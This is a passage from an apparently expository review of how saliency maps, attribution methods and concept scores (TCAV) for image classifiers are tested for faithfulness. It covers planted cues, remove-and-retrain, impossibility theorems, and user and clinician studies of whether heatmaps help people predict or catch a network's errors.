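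None of the five methods (gradient maps, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close to 100 per cent. (LIME switches parts of an image on and off and fits a simple linear model to the network's answers.) SHAP did best, with an average share of 69 per cent when the region covered 40 per cent of the image, compared with 40 per cent for a random map. The maps often located a watermark that was present but missed the region when the watermark's absence was the reason for the answer.

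This measure is strict for small cues. If a watermark covers 2 per cent of the image and its pixels score ten times as high as all the others, its share is only 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1), or 17 per cent, even though a user would see it immediately. This criticism is weaker for large regions. At 40 per cent of the image, SHAP's share of 69 per cent means that pixels inside the region scored on average only about three times as high as those outside.

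Zhou's team also made the birds partly informative again by keeping the original label with probability r. Suppose r is 0.8 and the network is perfectly accurate. Its accuracy is 1 with the alteration, whether or not it also sees the bird, at most 0.8 with the bird alone and 0.5 with neither. The Shapley value of the alteration is then at least:

½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35

The bird's contribution is at most ½ × [(0.8 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.15, so the alteration should receive at least 70 per cent of the total. In general, the alteration's share should be at least 1.5 − r. SHAP is designed to approximate Shapley values, but it followed the expected decline as r increased only for watermarks.

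In a similar test on beer reviews, the researchers again assigned labels at random and changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network was more than 97 per cent accurate. Articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and received 8.6 per cent of the network's attention weight, which people often read as a measure of importance. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before any real analysis, developers train a model that must use a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it.

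### Removing pixels and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed remove and retrain (ROAR), a test for ordinary photographs. The test uses a saliency method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, then replaces the highest-ranked ones with the average colour. A new network is trained from scratch on the altered images. If the method ranked the important pixels first, the new network should be much less accurate than one trained on images with randomly chosen pixels removed.

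Ordinary occlusion tests are hard to interpret because they skip the retraining, so a network may fail simply because it has never seen images with holes. When Hooker's team removed a random 90 per cent of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of an existing ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the drop therefore came from the images' unfamiliar appearance rather than from lost information.

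The team ran the test on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, training five networks for each setting. Gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random rankings or an edge detector. SmoothGrad also did no better than random. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, two variants of SmoothGrad, clearly beat chance. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. If a pixel's derivative is 3, −3, 3 and −3 in four noisy copies, SmoothGrad gives it a score of 0, SmoothGrad-Squared gives it 9, and VarGrad also marks it as important.

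The treatment of negative scores probably explains a small part of the bad result. Squaring the scores moves strongly negative pixels from the bottom of the ranking to the top. When Hooker and colleagues did this for the three basic methods, without averaging, the methods slightly outperformed random rankings. But the gain was far smaller than that of SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, and the researchers leave open why those two methods succeed.

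The test has two serious weaknesses. The first is that it measures the accuracy of a retrained network, which may rely on different features from the original. Suppose the original uses only one of two equally informative features, and a method correctly ranks that feature highest. When the test removes it, the retrained network learns to use the other, and accuracy doesn't fall. Zhou and colleagues object that the test would then reject a correct map. Hooker's team acknowledges this problem and removes pixels in several steps, so that accuracy drops sharply once all the redundant features are gone. This helps only if the method ranks all of those features highly, and a faithful method need not give a high score to a feature that the original network ignores.

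The other weakness is that the test favours blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM did well on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, whereas with Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels were removed. The researchers suspected that smoothness helped Grad-CAM, so they smoothed the maps from their own method, and its result rose to about Grad-CAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. A likely reason is that scattered holes leave neighbouring pixels from which a new network can recover the missing content, while a solid blob hides all of it.

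The two winners, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, had mixed results on the planted backgrounds. They were the only methods to score below 0.08 against the flat mask, but they scored highest against the lenient one. They may concentrate on a few background pixels, while a high score against the flat mask requires even coverage. Another planted-cue study, *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023), supports squaring. In it, a squared SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients did better than the plain version on a model with a known spurious correlation.

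### Identical answers, different maps

The right answer can also be known without planting a cue. If two networks perform the same computation on the same pictures, their explanations should be the same. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* calls this requirement input invariance. The earlier example with digits encoded from −1 to 0 is the simplest case, but any pattern m can be added to every image without changing the computation if each first-layer bias changes from b to b − w·m.

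Other patterns can change the map more. For the two-pixel classifier 3a − 2b and the image (0.5, 1), gradient times input gives (1.5, −2). Shifting by m = (1, −1) changes the image to (1.5, 0) and the classifier to 3a − 2b − 5, so the logit is still −0.5. Gradient times input now gives (4.5, 0), so the second pixel, which had the largest contribution in magnitude in the first map, now has a contribution of zero.

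When the researchers used a checkerboard as m, it appeared in the gradient-times-input maps of MNIST digits and in the Integrated Gradients maps with either a black or a zero baseline. They describe how to choose m so that a chosen picture, such as a hand-drawn cat, appears in the map of a digit. SmoothGrad has the same problem if the method it averages does.

Whether these maps are wrong is debatable, because gradient times input measures contributions relative to an input of zero, which represents a different picture in each encoding. Integrated Gradients avoids the problem if m is added to the baseline as well as to the input. Even so, a reader who doesn't know how the images are encoded cannot tell which parts of such a map come from the network. The gradient map and Guided Backpropagation are unaffected, but this is only weak evidence in favour of Guided Backpropagation, whose maps also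 barely change when the upper layers do.

### What complete scores cannot settle

These experiments all test particular methods on particular networks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, later published in PNAS) proves a general result for methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness is the summing property described earlier for Integrated Gradients; if the baseline consists of many inputs, the comparison is with their average output. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties, and people often cite these properties as reasons to trust the methods.

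The theorem concerns questions about a model's behaviour near the input, such as whether the output would rise if a feature increased slightly. It assumes that the baseline includes values outside this neighbourhood, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the family of possible models can combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as moderately large ReLU networks can.

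A model with one feature shows why such scores can fail. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. With a single feature, completeness forces the score to be f(2) − f(0), whatever happens in between. Three piecewise linear models, each described by its values at 0, 1 and 2, are enough:

| Model | f(0) | f(1) | f(2) | Score | Slope just below 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
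| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

If each model's last segment continues beyond 2, the slope is the same on both sides of the input. A and B get the same score, but increasing the feature raises A's output and lowers B's. A and C behave identically near the input, but C's score is zero, which a user might take to mean that the feature doesn't matter.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any feature and for any two local behaviours that a user wants to tell apart. If the user has only the score, then:

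true-negative rate ≤ 1 − true-positive rate

Both rates are for the worst-case model. A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, so no rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem's guarantee covers every model in the family, but ordinary training will never produce most of them, so the theorem doesn't prove that the scores are useless for real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues address this gap with a second proof and experiments. For the simple models axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the score has the wrong sign in 25 to 50 per cent of cases.

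The experiments used eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, with ten networks trained on each. They tested how well each method predicted whether increasing a feature would raise the network's output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests covered only single pixels, ten per image. A person looking at a heatmap wants to know about a whole region, such as a tag or a wing, so these experiments are less relevant to saliency maps than the theorem, which also extends to groups of features.

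The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, which is not complete. It correctly identifies whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the change to that feature is small enough, but how small depends on the model.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result about ranking features that carry nearly the same information. Equally good models may rely on different features, so a faithful ranking changes from one model to the next. A ranking that stays the same must either misrepresent some models or leave the features tied. Averaging over many models gives a stable result, but with such ties. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph often carry nearly the same information.

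### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their question precisely and then answer it by running the model. To find out whether a network uses a watermark, for example, a program can give the watermark's pixels many different values and check whether the output changes. The researchers prove that this works if the output cannot change arbitrarily fast. If it changes by at most L per unit of a feature, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ, then n random trials never raise a false alarm and detect the dependence with a probability of at least:

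1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials detect a dependence on one pixel with a probability of at least 92 per cent. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and detecting a dependence on a ten-pixel watermark with a probability above 90 per cent takes about 20,000 trials.

Checking a specific hypothesis can take much less work. The 2022 study found which models relied on the tag by adding it to untagged images and counting how many answers changed. The test needs only one extra run of the model per image and gave a clearer result than any of the maps in that study.

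The major limitation of direct queries is that the user must already have a cue in mind. Maps can sometimes supply one. In an example that Adebayo and colleagues cite, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME in 2016 to show that an Inception v3 network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. The snow was visible in the pictures they examined, and a person can easily see that it has nothing to do with being a wolf. When a map is used to confirm a suspected cue, the 2022 study recommends choosing images that contain the cue and a map for the class associated with it. Since maps of normal models also highlighted the tag, a user who finds snow or a tag in a heatmap should still remove it from the image and see whether the answer changes.

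## What must the reader of a heatmap work out alone?

The reader of a heatmap must work out which property of a highlighted region affected the network's output, whether that property matters in other images too, and whether to believe this map or a different one produced by another method. Even a perfectly faithful map leaves these questions open. In experiments, heatmaps helped people predict a network's answers on some tasks but rarely helped them notice its mistakes.

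### A place, not a property

Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat" and the map highlights the ears. The network may have responded to their pointed tips, their colour, the texture of the fur or the contrast with the wall behind them. All of these occupy the same pixels, so each could produce the same bright patch. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the difference between "where" and "what". The reader learns that the ears mattered but must work out which of these properties the network used.

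Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, compares saliency maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky. The map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute", so it explains the correct label no better than the wrong one. Rudin also criticises researchers who publish only the map for the correct class. Their readers take the highlighted dog as a good reason for the label, but they might see the same map if the network were wrong about every picture.

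One photograph can't show how often maps for different classes look alike, and the similarity could have two causes. Some methods produce nearly the same map for every class because of the way they pass scores backwards, as with the Persian cat and the spaniel. A user can avoid that by choosing another method. But a network may also use the dog's face to compute both logits. Two faithful maps would then highlight the same face, and the reader would still have to find out how it affected each logit. Rudin does accept that a map can show which parts of an image the classifier doesn't use.

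Some things that influence a network's answer have no location in the image. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that contrast and lighting belong to the whole image, so no group of pixels can represent them. A map also cannot highlight something missing from the image, such as the legs of a horse standing in tall grass. In their user study, maps for objects the network had missed usually highlighted very little.

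### One picture at a time

A saliency map describes one image, while users often want to know how the network treats a whole class. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) give the example of two cat photographs whose maps both highlight the ears, one more brightly than the other. To learn how important ears are for the answer "cat", the reader has to go through many maps, decide which bright patches show the same feature from different angles and at different sizes, and estimate how often it matters. The choice of photographs can bias the result, and Alqaraawi's team found very little research on which ones a user should look at.

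A map also doesn't show how features work together. Take two classifiers for images with two pixels, a and b:

f = a × b

g = a + b − 1

For the image (a, b) = (1, 1), classifiers f and g both output a logit of 1, and their gradient and gradient-times-input maps are all (1, 1). But the classifiers respond differently when b drops to 0: f is then 0 however bright a is, while g returns to 1 if a rises to 2. If a and b stood for a cat's ears and snout, f would require both, while in g more of one could compensate for less of the other. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives different scores, (0.5, 0.5) for f and (1, 1) for g. Rescaling the maps for display removes this difference, leaving two equally bright pixels in each.

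Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues also object that users can't control which concepts a heatmap picks up. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives examples of what people really want to ask, such as whether the concept "glass" or "paper" mattered more. To answer this from a heatmap, the reader has to decide which pixels belong to each concept and compare their scores by eye. This is hardly possible when a concept is spread over the whole picture, as in another of the textbook's examples, whether it mattered for the answer "doctor" that the person in the photograph was a woman.

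### Which map to believe

Different methods often give different maps for the same answer, and the reader has to choose between them. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) found that 84 per cent of the data scientists they interviewed had encountered disagreeing explanations in their daily work. According to *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), they argue that practitioners facing such disagreement have little concrete evidence about which explanation, if any, to trust.

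Some of this disagreement is harmless. The gradient map and gradient times input measure different things, and a reader who knows this can pick the one that fits their question. But most doctors, for example, don't have the mathematical knowledge to do this, and that knowledge doesn't help when two methods meant to measure the same thing disagree.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting maps, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Practitioners who never see a disagreement also lose a warning that at least one map may be misleading.

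In medicine, the reader has to apply the map to a particular patient. If a map highlights part of a lung, the network may have responded to a shadow, a tube or the edge of the heart. A doctor who sees a shadow there will probably assume the network responded to it. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that failures of current explanation methods can cause problems for decisions about individual patients. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on clinical decision support, adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation in the model for a cause of disease.

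Ghassemi and colleagues caution against requiring explanations for clinical use and would rather have developers validate their models rigorously, both internally and externally. Unlike heatmaps, validation measures how often a model is wrong. But it doesn't show whether the model is wrong about the patient in front of the doctor, and people hope explanations will help with that.

Whether explanations help depends on their readers as well as on the method. Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* that transparency is a relationship between an algorithm and its users, not a property of the model, so developers have to test explanations on people. Researchers have tested different things. In some studies people predict the model's answers, in some they try to catch its errors, and in others they say how far they trust it. Good results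 on one test don't guarantee good results on another. For instance, someone who trusts a model completely can predict its correct answers very well without ever catching an error.

### Image or caption?

People have to read a map correctly before they can use it for any of this. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues tested whether they do, using networks for which the researchers knew the right reading, at least roughly. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each on a version of the photographs with a different share of wrong captions. These ranged from a version in which every caption named the object to one in which a random word replaced every name.

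A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption, or both. To find out which, the researchers measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions. They concluded that all four networks relied more on the image than on the caption to recognise cabs. For cucumbers, the balance varied between networks.

They then recruited 50 people online to judge maps for the two networks at the extremes. Each person worked with one network and completed six tasks, covering three classes and two methods (Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad). In each task they saw four photographs with their maps, then rated the importance of the image and of the caption on a ten-point scale.

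Participants identified the more important element in only about 52 per cent of 300 answers, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In more than half of the conditions, either the two ratings did not differ significantly or the wrong element was rated higher. For example, people who saw cab maps for the network trained on reliable captions wrongly thought that the caption mattered more. Participants were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one method's maps conveyed the right answer, the other method's maps did not, so a user who saw both would have had another disagreement to settle.

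Concept scores from TCAV, the researchers' own method, followed the accuracies much more closely. For cabs, the score for the image was high in all four networks. For cucumbers, it rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the accuracy on photographs without captions. The networks therefore contained the information, but the readers didn't get it from the maps.

The comparison favours the concept scores, though. A concept score summarises a whole class, while the participants saw four photographs at a time. The researchers also compared the scores with the accuracies themselves and didn't test whether other people could interpret the scores. The accuracies don't fully show what the network relies on, because a network that recognises cabs without a caption may still follow the caption when there is one.

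The experiment can't show whether the maps or the readers were at fault. Lettering has sharp edges, which some methods highlight regardless of what the network has learned. A careful reader may therefore have drawn a reasonable conclusion from a misleading map. Either way, the user ends up with the wrong idea of what the network relies on.

### Predicting the network's answer

If people understand a network, they should be able to predict its answers to new images. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested this with 64 people who had a technical background. They used a VGG16 retrained to name 20 kinds of object in photographs, and deliberately left it less accurate than the best networks of the time. Participants predicted whether the network would report a cat in seven photographs and a horse in seven others. For each photograph, they saw 12 similar ones from the training data, including some that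 the network had got wrong. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples, made with a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they had to make a prediction about.

Participants with maps predicted 60.7 per cent of the answers correctly, and those without maps 55.1 per cent. The difference is less than one photograph in 14 and only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The maps did not affect participants' confidence. Showing the network's numerical scores for each class did not significantly change accuracy.

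Across all groups, participants correctly predicted 79.4 per cent of the network's answers when it recognised an animal that was there. They predicted 46.9 per cent of its false alarms and 36.7 per cent of the cases in which it missed an animal. Participants expected the network to be right 67.3 per cent of the time, but it was right on only 42.9 per cent of these photographs.

The paper's conclusion gives different figures, 49.2 per cent for false alarms and 43.8 per cent for missed animals, without explaining the difference. They may be the results for the participants who saw maps, since they fit that group's overall average. If so, the success rate for missed animals would have been about 30 per cent without maps and 44 per cent with them, while the rate for correctly recognised animals would have been about 79 per cent in both cases. The maps would then have helped mainly by making people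 less optimistic. This is only a reconstruction, and Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design doesn't allow conclusions about particular kinds of error.

The maps influenced what people noticed. The researchers asked participants which features the network was sensitive to and sorted the replies into features that a map could highlight, such as legs or fur, and general ones, such as background or image quality. Features that a map could highlight made up 83.9 per cent of the replies from people who saw maps and 54.6 per cent from people who didn't. Nobody established which features the VGG16 used, so these figures don't show whether the maps directed attention to the right ones. If poor lighting caused some of the errors, the maps may have distracted people from it.

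Colin and colleagues used three tasks and six attribution methods. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the results of the 723 who passed their checks. Each participant studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new ones, and repeated this twice with other images. The maps appeared only during the study phase. If they had also appeared during prediction, participants could have predicted perfectly from a map that encoded the answer, without learning how the network works.

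In the first task, the network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it distinguished two plant families by their leaves, which people without botanical training find hard. In the third, a ResNet-50 often confused two species of fox. Recognizing the animals did not help in the husky and fox tasks, because the network was wrong on half of the images shown.

For each method, the researchers divided the accuracy of people who had seen its maps by that of people who had seen none:

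accuracy with maps / accuracy without maps

A value above 1 means that the maps helped. An asterisk marks results that were significantly better than having no map:

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
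| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The control map was computed from the image alone, without the network, to check whether any map would make people concentrate harder and so do better. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The data don't fully support this, because the drops in performance were small and, on the leaf images, people with the control map did slightly better than people with no map.

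In the husky and wolf task, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1 per cent of the network's answers after the third round, compared with 62.9 per cent for those without maps. Knowing which part of the image the network uses is nearly enough for this task, since a person who sees a highlighted patch of snow can guess the rule. The leaf task required finer detail, such as veins and edges, which may be why Grad-CAM's blurry maps lost their advantage and the gradient map did well.

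No method helped with the foxes. To find out why, Colin and colleagues first measured each method's faithfulness with an occlusion test. Methods that scored higher weren't more useful to people, and if anything were less useful. Simpler maps (those that compress to a smaller file) were associated with better predictions on the huskies, but simplicity didn't explain the failure on the foxes.

The best predictor of how much the maps helped was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, with more similar regions making the maps less helpful. This fits the "where" and "what" argument, because knowing that the network uses the ears of both foxes is little help if their ears look nearly the same.

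The explanation is plausible, but it is based on three tasks that differ in many other ways. On the foxes, people without maps correctly predicted only about 60 per cent of the network's answers, which is close to guessing, and 15 examples may have been too few to learn when this network makes mistakes. One pair of fox species is also limited evidence for a conclusion about ImageNet.

Identifying an answer the network has already given should be easier than predicting a new one. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of online studies with 50 people each. In some of them, participants saw four heatmaps of the same photograph, one for each of four unnamed classes, and guessed which class the network had chosen. One of the networks, BagNet, adds up evidence for each class from small regions of the image and chooses the class with the highest total. Its heatmaps show this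 evidence, so participants only had to pick the reddest map.

On photographs of birds, people picked the right BagNet map 50.4 per cent of the time when the network had identified the bird correctly, and 30.0 per cent when it hadn't. Guessing gives 25 per cent. With Grad-CAM maps for an ordinary network, the figures were 69.2 and 53.6 per cent. BagNet's maps contain the information about its decision by design, so people failed because they misread the maps, not because the maps were unfaithful. The maps for the leading classes probably look too similar for people to add up the difference by eye.

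### Catching wrong answers

The main purpose of *HIVE* was to test whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. In one task, participants saw a single answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and chose the one they thought was correct. The researchers hid the class names so that nobody could rely on their own knowledge of birds or objects. These are the results for the two kinds of heatmap, in per cent:

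| Photographs and maps | Believed a correct answer | Believed a wrong answer | Chose the correct class when the network was right | Chose the correct class when the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 | 32.0 |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 70.8 | 55.2 | 51.2 | 30.0 |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 26.0 |

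People shown Grad-CAM heatmaps for a network's bird classifications believed its wrong answers almost as often as its correct ones. The heatmaps were least useful when the network was wrong, which is when users most need help. In those cases, people's choices among four classes were close to chance.

Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute people's belief in wrong answers to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust. Their data don't quite establish this, because no group judged single answers without an explanation. People may tend to say that a computer is right whether or not they see a map. This doesn't affect the finding that the maps hardly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticizes *HIVE*'s method, objecting that people's ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. That objection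 applies less to choosing one of four classes, where there is a right answer.

Developers often evaluate heatmaps by how well they locate the object, so the researchers also checked whether people did better with maps that located it more accurately. They found no meaningful relationship. They acknowledge that their participants were not experts, and that bird specialists might use the same maps differently.

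Doctors who read X-rays are experts in the images, though not necessarily in neural networks. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heatmaps protect them from a biased model. The medical news site MDedge reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants each assessed nine patient cases for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some cases came with predictions from an AI model. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with these predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

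According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study (2023), clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 points over the baseline when they used an ordinary model with explanations. It fell 11.3 points when they were shown predictions from a systematically biased model, and explanations did not mitigate the harm. The problem was visible in the maps, which explicitly highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density in patients over 80, the University of Michigan reports in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

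Shortcuts in medical images are harder to recognise than the planted backgrounds, because anyone can see that a bamboo forest is not part of a dog. When a heatmap highlights a bone in a chest X-ray, it shows the clinician only the location. While assessing a patient, the clinician has to work out that the network is responding to the bone's density, that density is a sign of age, and that the network is using age as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

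Studies in which the advice is always right can't show whether explanations help people catch errors. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), physicians reviewed eight chest X-rays with expert-verified advice, with or without marks showing where the problem was. As the title indicates, the marked advice benefited physicians who weren't specialists in the task. Such marks could also make wrong advice more convincing, but the experiment included no wrong advice.

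*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared local explanations, such as heatmaps, which concern the X-ray at hand, with global explanations of how the system works in general. In the study, 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, each evaluated eight chest X-rays with suggestions from a simulated AI assistant (Applied Radiology, *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*). The type of explanation affected both their diagnostic performance and their trust in the advice, even when they were not aware of it, so it is risky to rely on doctors' own opinions about which explanations help them. Because the assistant was simulated, the study tested the form of an explanation and not whether an attribution method can reveal a real network's faults.

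The 2026 study *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* is somewhat more encouraging. It interviewed radiologists who had used several types of explanation for software that determines how far a cancer has spread. One type let them verify individual lesions, and their confidence in the system fell when this exposed an error. However, it didn't let them evaluate how the system got from the lesions to the stage. This closely matches the "where" and "what" argument, although the findings are themes from interviews, not measured rates of error detection.

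The form of a written explanation also matters. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports on a 2026 study in which radiologists used advice from a language model. They made the best diagnoses and relied on the advice more appropriately when it included step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, though a familiar format for doctors, made them more likely to follow incorrect suggestions.

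### Trusting the model

Trust is easier to measure than understanding, because researchers can ask people about it. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024) reviewed seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one reached no clear conclusion. In one survey, 70 per cent of pathologists agreed that highlighted areas in the images had increased their trust.

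An explanation should raise people's trust in a model's right answers and lower it in wrong ones. If it raises trust in both, people may accept more errors. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a study by Bussone and others in which a fuller explanation made primary care physicians rely too much on a diagnostic system, even though the physicians knew it could be wrong.

An explanation can increase trust even when it contains no information. In another study that Alqaraawi's team describes, Lai and Tan asked people to identify deceptive reviews with the help of a machine-learning model. Highlighting words in the reviews increased people's trust in the model's predictions, even when a program chose the words at random. The study works like a randomisation test for readers, and they failed it because their trust rose whether or not the highlighting had anything to do with the model.

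People also value explanations that have not helped them much. At the end of the *HIVE* studies, participants learned how well they had done, and their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5. The researchers then asked them how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to use it instead of the one they had just seen. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones such as self-driving cars. The choice was hypothetical, and these averages include studies of explanations other than heatmaps. Some people may reasonably want an explanation to examine a decision afterwards. But a user who gives up 10.9 points of accuracy for a heatmap accepts about 11 more wrong answers in every 100, and the same studies give little reason to think that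 the heatmap will help them find those errors.

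## Do explanations by concept remove these shortcomings?

Explanations by concept remove only some of these shortcomings. They identify a property that mattered, such as stripes for the answer "zebra", rather than just a location, and they cover a whole class instead of one photograph. But the result depends on the images that define the concept, which is a new weakness. It is unclear whether such explanations could look convincing for an untrained network, because few researchers have checked.

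### From example images to a score

The best-known method is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the paper with the caption experiment. A user who wants to know whether stripes matter for the answer "zebra" takes five steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
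2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, and take the direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side. This direction is the concept activation vector (CAV).
4. For each photograph of a zebra, measure how the zebra logit changes when the activations move slightly in that direction.
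5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the logit rises.

The fourth step uses the gradient of the logit S with respect to the layer's activations h, multiplied by the concept direction v:

sensitivity = ∇S(h) · v

Suppose the layer has two units, and the classifier calls an image striped if 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ is greater than 1. The direction at right angles to this boundary is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient of the zebra logit for one photograph is (0.4, −0.1), the sensitivity is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.16, so moving the activations slightly in that direction would raise the logit. If the sensitivity is positive for 8 of 10 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

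The classifier alone would show only that the layer contains information about stripes. The gradient tests whether the network uses that information. A concept the network ignores should have positive and negative sensitivities about equally often, so its score should be near 0.5. A score near 0 means the concept counts against the class.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a direction. To guard against meaningless concepts, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues retrain the classifier, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogleNet, a network trained on ImageNet, this test removed a misleadingly high score for "dotted" in zebras.

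A statistically significant score may still be close to 0.5. If the scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error over 500 runs is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 is easily significant. All 500 runs also use the same concept pictures, so repeating the runs cannot reveal a fault in the pictures.

### Zebras and eye scans

In GoogleNet, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues found that stripes were important for zebras and the colour red for fire engines. The concept "female" was highly relevant to aprons, and 30 pictures of arms from a search engine were enough to show that arms mattered for dumbbells. Many of these scores are relative, meaning that the classifier separated striped textures from dotted and meshed ones rather than from random pictures. Stripes mattered in earlier layers, while the association of ping-pong balls with a particular race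 grew stronger towards the output.

Most of these findings match what people would expect, which is weak evidence that they are right. A medical example is more informative because the scores partly differed from an expert's judgment. The network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the signs doctors look for had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 also had a high score. The network often graded mild (grade 1) cases as grade 2, and the doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1.

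A heatmap can't give this kind of class-wide answer, but the score explains the errors less well than it seems to. A high score means that aneurysms raise the grade 1 logit, which by itself makes grade 1 more likely. To explain why the model predicted grade 2 instead, the researchers would have needed to measure how sensitive the difference between the two logits is to aneurysms.

### Would an untrained network get a score too?

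The significance test randomises the comparison pictures but not the network's weights, so an untrained network could pass it. It therefore doesn't replace the weight randomisation test.

A concept direction can exist in a network with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which linear classifiers did surprisingly well on features from convolutional networks of this kind. Stripes and colours are probably easy to separate using such features.

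At the last layer before the logits, the zebra logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient is the same for every image. If the random weights are (−0.5, 0.9), the sensitivity to the direction (0.6, 0.8) is −0.3 + 0.72 = 0.42 for every image, and the TCAV score is 1. If retraining the concept classifier turns the direction only slightly, the score stays at 1 and stripes pass the significance test. Another random draw of the weights might give a score of 0, which would also be significant.

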